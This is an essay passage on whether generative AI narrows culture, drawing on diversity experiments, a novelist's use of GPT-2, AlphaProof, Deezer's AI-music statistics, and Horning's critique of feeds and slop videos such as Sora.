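The number of users matters too. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express this in a formula. If a share x of people use the same model, the expected difference between two works picked at random is

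(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B,

where H is the average difference between two unaided works, A is the difference between two works made with the model, and B is the difference between one of each. When x is small, the term with A hardly counts. A model with a peculiar style can then add variety, provided that B is greater than H. When everyone uses the model, only A is left.

In the experiments on short stories and scientific hypotheses, diversity generally fell as more people used the model, and it fell fastest when people copied its answer. A mixture of models and more back-and-forth between person and model reduced the loss.

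### A novelist and a proof

The novelist Christopher Sorrentino has had the opposite experience. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* (2026), he recalls abandoning two novels he found stale and cautious. While working on the second, he began playing with InferKit, a tool that continued whatever text he gave it, and it produced looping, obsessive prose of a kind he admired in Thomas Bernhard. Later, when he was using GPT-2 to write dialogue for a group of housewives, a man called Lance, whom he had not invented, appeared in the output. He kept asking about Lance, who became an absent figure affecting at least four characters in the finished story.

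Sorrentino's account shows that using a model need not make a writer more conventional. It also fits the widow example. Much of the strangeness came from InferKit and GPT-2, early tools that continued text, whereas he found ChatGPT's first attempts at novels full of clichés and stock characters. He sometimes asked GPT-4 to imitate GPT-2 to get a muddled effect.

He was also selecting for oddness. His exchanges with GPT-2 for the story about Lance fill more than eighty pages, and the story is about twenty. A search engine that ranks pictures by clicks would instead select what most people like. One novelist's freedom is also weak evidence of how varied the output of millions of less patient users is.

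Mathematics is a stronger counterexample to the claim that models can only recombine what is typical. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AlphaProof combines a language model pretrained to predict text with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and learns from the proofs that succeed. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so AlphaProof had no published solutions to copy.

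A model searching for a proof only has to succeed once. A computer can reject any number of failed attempts, and it doesn't matter if every successful one produces the same proof. A birthday poem or a picture for a slideshow has no such test. The person who asked for it may accept the first answer, and whether culture narrows depends on how similar that answer is to everyone else's. A very capable model can therefore still narrow the range of what people make. In the experiments by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's product ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth for purchase intent, but they were also much more alike.

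## Songs and videos made for feeds

Horning also applies his account of feeds to music in *Internal exile*. *The songs remain the same* begins with a survey by the streaming service Deezer, which reported that 97% of people could not tell two AI-generated songs from one human song. The issue is undated, but Horning calls the survey recent, and Deezer announced it on November 12, 2025. He doubts the number, asking whether only about 67% would be wrong if everyone guessed.

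### A result worse than guessing

The failure rate expected from guessing depends on the task. The Independent reported that participants had failed to pick out the human song. Someone who picks one of three songs at random is wrong two thirds of the time, which gives Horning's figure. But according to Deezer (2025), the polling company Ipsos asked participants whether each of three tracks was fully AI-generated, in an online survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries between October 6 and 10, 2025. O'Brien reports in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that a single wrong answer counted as failure. Someone who labels each track by tossing a coin gets all three right only (1/2)³ = 12.5% of the time, so 87.5% of guessers would fail.

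Horning's 67% is therefore too low, but he was right to be suspicious, because on either reading, 97% is worse than guessing. He suggests that people may hear a difference and draw the wrong conclusion from it, or may call anything that sounds like music real.

The second explanation could produce the result by itself. Suppose listeners hear no difference and call each track human with probability h. They pass only if they call both AI tracks AI and the remaining track human, which happens with probability h(1 − h)². If h is 0.81, about 3% pass, as in the survey, and listeners label about 40% of the individual tracks correctly. When O'Brien played Deezer's three tracks to ten people, they labelled 43% correctly. Ten people is too small a sample to prove much, though, and several of them guessed that one song was real because it sounded so obviously AI that they thought it had to be a trap,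 which fits Horning's first explanation.

Horning also wonders how Deezer chose the human music, and guesses that it avoided eccentrics such as Jandek and the Shaggs. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reported that all three tracks were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. A single old rock song does not represent human music well. Scientific American described a separate study that used thousands of songs made with the generator Suno. Participants who heard pairs of songs identified the AI one 53% of the time, close to chance, but the result was different when the two songs were similar in style. Many listeners clearly struggle to identify AI music, but the 97% figure exaggerates how badly.

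### How a song reaches its listener

Horning thinks the survey's question is the wrong one. People built the software, trained it on human recordings and typed the prompts, so no song is purely a machine's work. Much human music also follows a formula. For him, whether music is real depends mostly on how he comes to hear it. Music in a hotel lobby often seems fake to him, while anything a friend plays him counts as real. He mainly argues that automating the circulation of music changes how people appreciate it more than automating its production does. He adds that the two are merging, because people can now make music solely to distribute it. He worries that music will become "less of something that people would bother to share or bond over."

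Horning's evidence is mostly his own behaviour. He had little music growing up and now has a nearly limitless supply. Nothing forces him to hear an album twice, so he does it less and less often. He works through a playlist of things he has never played and mentally ticks them off. He calls this "procedural listening" and compares it to reading mystery novels only to learn how someone solved the crime. He finds himself listening as if all anyone could want were to say "Next," though he would like art to interrupt the rhythm of the feed.

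All of this happened with music made by people, so it is unclear what is left to attribute to AI. A commenter on the post blamed commodification, arguing that capital must turn over ever faster, which requires people to consume quickly and without reflection. Horning gave a similar explanation in 2020 for why people let feeds decide what they want. Neither explanation requires generative AI.

A feed can only recommend songs that exist. AI could remove that limit, and Horning imagines algorithms that compose new songs from his browsing habits. Each song would be new but still what he is supposed to hear, with no musician's quirks in the way. This would extend habits he already has, which AI did not cause. His example of AI music, Breaking Rust, is less personalized, because its songs reached Billboard's country charts and a hit is the same song for many listeners.

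### Flusser's loop

To explain where this might lead, Horning turns to the media theorist Vilém Flusser and his 1985 book *Into the Universe of Technical Images*. Flusser argues that images now "program" the people who receive them, who no longer use them as windows on a shared world. The images press people to act, for example to buy soap, go on holiday or vote for a party. People also react inwardly, and a feedback loop carries their reactions back to the senders, who adjust the images to suit the receivers. The receivers in turn grow more like the people the images are meant for.

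On this view, social media replaces social life with media. If a feed was never really for communicating with others, a platform can fill it more efficiently with generated material. Horning thinks generated music could work the same way. Freedom would then mean "an ability to get more compelling images sent at you" rather than the ability to intervene in history.

Recommendation systems do routinely learn from what people play and skip, but Horning's argument depends on the other half of this loop, in which listeners change to suit the feed. That is much harder to establish, because a service that learned a fixed taste more and more precisely would also send better-fitting playlists every month. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly giving similar people different feeds and later observing what they looked for unprompted, but Horning cites no such experiment.

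His own listening is an awkward example too, because what he describes as momentum without a purpose, someone else might call getting to know jazz. He heard a song from a Hank Garland album, wondered who was playing the vibraphone, and went on to listen to several of Gary Burton's records. Then he read that the drummer Jack DeJohnette had died, noticed some overlap with Burton, and followed that for a while.

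### Endless versions of a song

The musician Brian Eno has long promoted generative music, in which a system produces a piece differently each time. Horning discusses an essay on Eno by the critic Ian Penman in the *London Review of Books*. Eno likes the idea that a piece has no definitive version, and has asked whether replaying favourites will one day seem ludicrous. Penman answers that a listener would have to play generative music over and over to notice the tiny differences. He finds more in the Rolling Stones' "Street Fighting Man", which can still make him dizzy after decades. Horning first thought Eno was being ludicrous, but then remembered how rarely he replays anything himself.

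Horning argues that a recording can keep surprising its listeners because the people who made it are inexhaustibly complex, as are the others who hear it and find meanings in it. A model with trillions of parameters can produce enough permutations to make each piece unique, but "with no one invested in its being any way in particular." Here he applies his idea of reciprocal human investment to an audience rather than a correspondent. He had missed having such an audience when he read *Tristano*, a 1966 experimental novel by Nanni Balestrini in which each copy is unique, because reading a book that no one else would ever read seemed totally pointless to him.

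The contrast holds better for Eno than for most AI songs. A Breaking Rust track is the same recording at every play, so people can replay it, argue about it and send it to their friends. Horning has said that he takes anything a friend plays as real. If listeners supply part of a song's depth, they can give some to a generated song too, and it would lack only what a human maker puts in. Horning never says how much that part matters, and he has played albums by human musicians once and moved on, despite the musicians' complexity.

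Horning thinks he would have to change his relation to media networks, and he does not expect a great record to rescue him. He doubts Flusser's proposal for making that change. Flusser blamed a structure in which a few centres send images to everyone else, and hoped that people would bypass the centres and play creatively with one another, in a network evolving toward a collective mind. Horning finds this hard to believe after social media, crypto and AI, whose promoters all used similar language. The "fatal strategies" of the philosopher Jean Baudrillard seem more plausible to him, though also impossible to carry out. He would rather just make himself play "Street Fighting Man" again, and ends by wondering whether buying it on vinyl would help. The joke fits his argument because vinyl would change only how he gets the song, not the song itself.

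### Half of the uploads, few of the plays

Deezer restricts the circulation of AI music without banning it. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a company announcement from October (Wendel, 2026), Deezer labels songs it detects as fully AI-generated and leaves them out of algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, though users can still search for them. The table draws on the announcement, Deezer's 2025 release and The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

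| Date of report | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of daily uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | more than 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | about 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | more than 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Genuine listening is even lower. Wendel reports that up to 85% of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone manipulated the play count, and Deezer pays no royalties for them. If that rate still held, real plays of AI songs could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Much of this music is like the emails Lincoln Michel imagined, which nobody writes or reads, except that the uploader hopes to make money.

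These figures fit Horning's claim that circulation matters most, since AI songs make up about half of the new songs on Deezer and very little of what people play. But new songs compete with Deezer's existing catalog, and most new human songs may get few plays too. Because Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations, a fair test would compare new AI songs with new human songs that were also left out.

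AI music seems to spread further where platforms do not restrict it. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) describes a band whose generic psychedelic rock ended up in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist. In April 2026 The Star reported that AI bands on Spotify were getting millions of streams without telling listeners how the music was made. According to O'Brien, Spotify announced a spam filter and rules against impersonation in late 2025, but it preferred to rely on credits supplied by artists and record companies rather than label every AI song.

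*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who switched to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying poll of a different group, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The gap may well be real, but a single track is enough to count someone in the 57%, and the result depends on how rarely Deezer's detector makes mistakes. A detector that wrongly flagged one human song in a thousand would flag at least one song in 63% of libraries containing 1,000 human songs.

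The same poll poses a problem for Horning's view that the line between human and machine production is not especially relevant. Four in five respondents wanted labels on AI music. But 45% would accept a favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% would find it unacceptable for that artist to create a full track with little human involvement. Many listeners evidently care how music is produced, but they seem to be bothered by the absence of a person, as Horning is.

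Deezer has continued to tighten its rules. In July, Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (2026) reported that the company would delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for months. Deezer has also promised a setting that removes fully AI-generated music from search results, due in December according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026). The setting will not cover songs made with some AI assistance, which are harder to detect.

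A platform's incentive to hold attention does not by itself predict this. Deezer pays artists from a shared pool of royalties that fraudulent songs would dilute, and it licenses its detection software to other companies, so it benefits both from restricting AI music and from publicising how much of it there is. Meta, which depends on attention, has promoted generated material. In July 2026 it launched Pocket, an app that *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences* (Gangwar, 2026) describes as a way to make small games with AI and browse other people's in a feed.

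### What slop videos are for

The issue of *Internal exile* before the one on music, "There are too many waterfalls here", is about slop, a pejorative for cheap AI-generated material published in bulk. In the opening, which Reletter reproduces, Horning argues that any interpretation of slop videos should start with their primary purpose, "to serve as advertisements for AI companies." He cites comments by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as evidence.

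Meta and OpenAI had just opened feeds of such videos. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, describes opening the Meta AI app to an endless stream of clips, including a breakdancing mouse with 1,000 likes and 12 mostly senseless comments. OpenAI's app, Sora, let people generate videos, remix one another's and insert themselves or their friends as "cameos". Altman's launch message, reproduced in *sora and the big bright screen slop machine*, supports Horning by praising Sora 2, the model behind the app, as "a tremendous research achievement". But Altman also called Sora the most fun he had had with a new product in a long time, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) suggests a different motive, which was to win attention, and potentially advertising money, from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. On that account, Sora was meant to carry other companies'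 advertisements, much as Horning's earlier theory of feeds would predict.

Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* reported that Sora, OpenAI's video app, passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT, but had left the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States by January 2026. Grzybowski, in *OpenAI*, cites estimates that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to just over 1.1 million in February. On March 24 OpenAI announced that it would close both the app and the service that let developers use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using significant computing power when OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus.

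A company might drop an expensive advertisement once it had served its purpose, but it would also drop a product that was losing its audience. Sora's cost makes Horning's reading of it as an advertisement a little more plausible. Newport pointed out in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that people needed a paid ChatGPT account to make videos, while TikTok is so much cheaper to run that it can stay free and pay its creators. But Sora also had a service for outside developers, which a publicity stunt would hardly have needed.

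His claim fits Meta less well, because Meta earns its money from the attention its feeds hold and has less need to advertise a model. Meta has also stayed with generated video. In July 2026, its *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* presented new models for making pictures and video, though this doesn't show how many people watch Vibes. Meta also tries out many products, and by December 1 it had announced its twelfth new app of the year, according to *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026).

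Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first thought Vibes was the better of the two feeds and Sora a gimmick. In *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* he changes his mind, because far more people preferred Sora and those who loved it spent hours making things. He had relied on an old rule that 90% of users consume, 9% edit or distribute, and 1% create. He now suspects the rule partly reflects how hard creating used to be. Many people have ideas for videos but lack the time, skill or equipment to make them, and Sora removed those obstacles. He also thought that Instagram, by filling its feed with entertainment from strangers, had left room for an app organised around friends.

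The cameos are a difficult case for Horning. A person who puts a friend into a silly video has at least thought of that friend and made something they can both laugh about. The writing experiments in which a human plan restored some variety also support Thompson's view that supplying the idea matters. But Thompson was judging by the first week's charts. Downloads count only new users, but Grzybowski adds that the number of active users peaked in December and then kept falling, so many people may have enjoyed creating partly because it was new. Horning had noticed the same effect of novelty in his own listening.

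In *Slop implies capability*, Andy Masley responds to people who took Sora as proof that AI is a useless fad. He discusses a video of a horse riding skateboards over a ramp. Nobody gave the model rules for how horses move or what skateboards are. It learned these patterns from a huge number of videos, and Masley argues that a method able to do this can also do useful things. A reader objected that many different drawings of a crab would satisfy someone, but an equation may have only one solution, so success at the first kind of task does not guarantee success at the second. This is a fair criticism of Masley's inference, though AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions show that AI can do the second kind too.

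Horning is asking what the videos are for, not whether the technology works, so Masley's argument does not contradict him. In one respect it supports him, because Masley watched a pointless clip of a horse and concluded that the technology behind it could surely help with weather forecasting. A company advertising its models would want people to draw that sort of conclusion.
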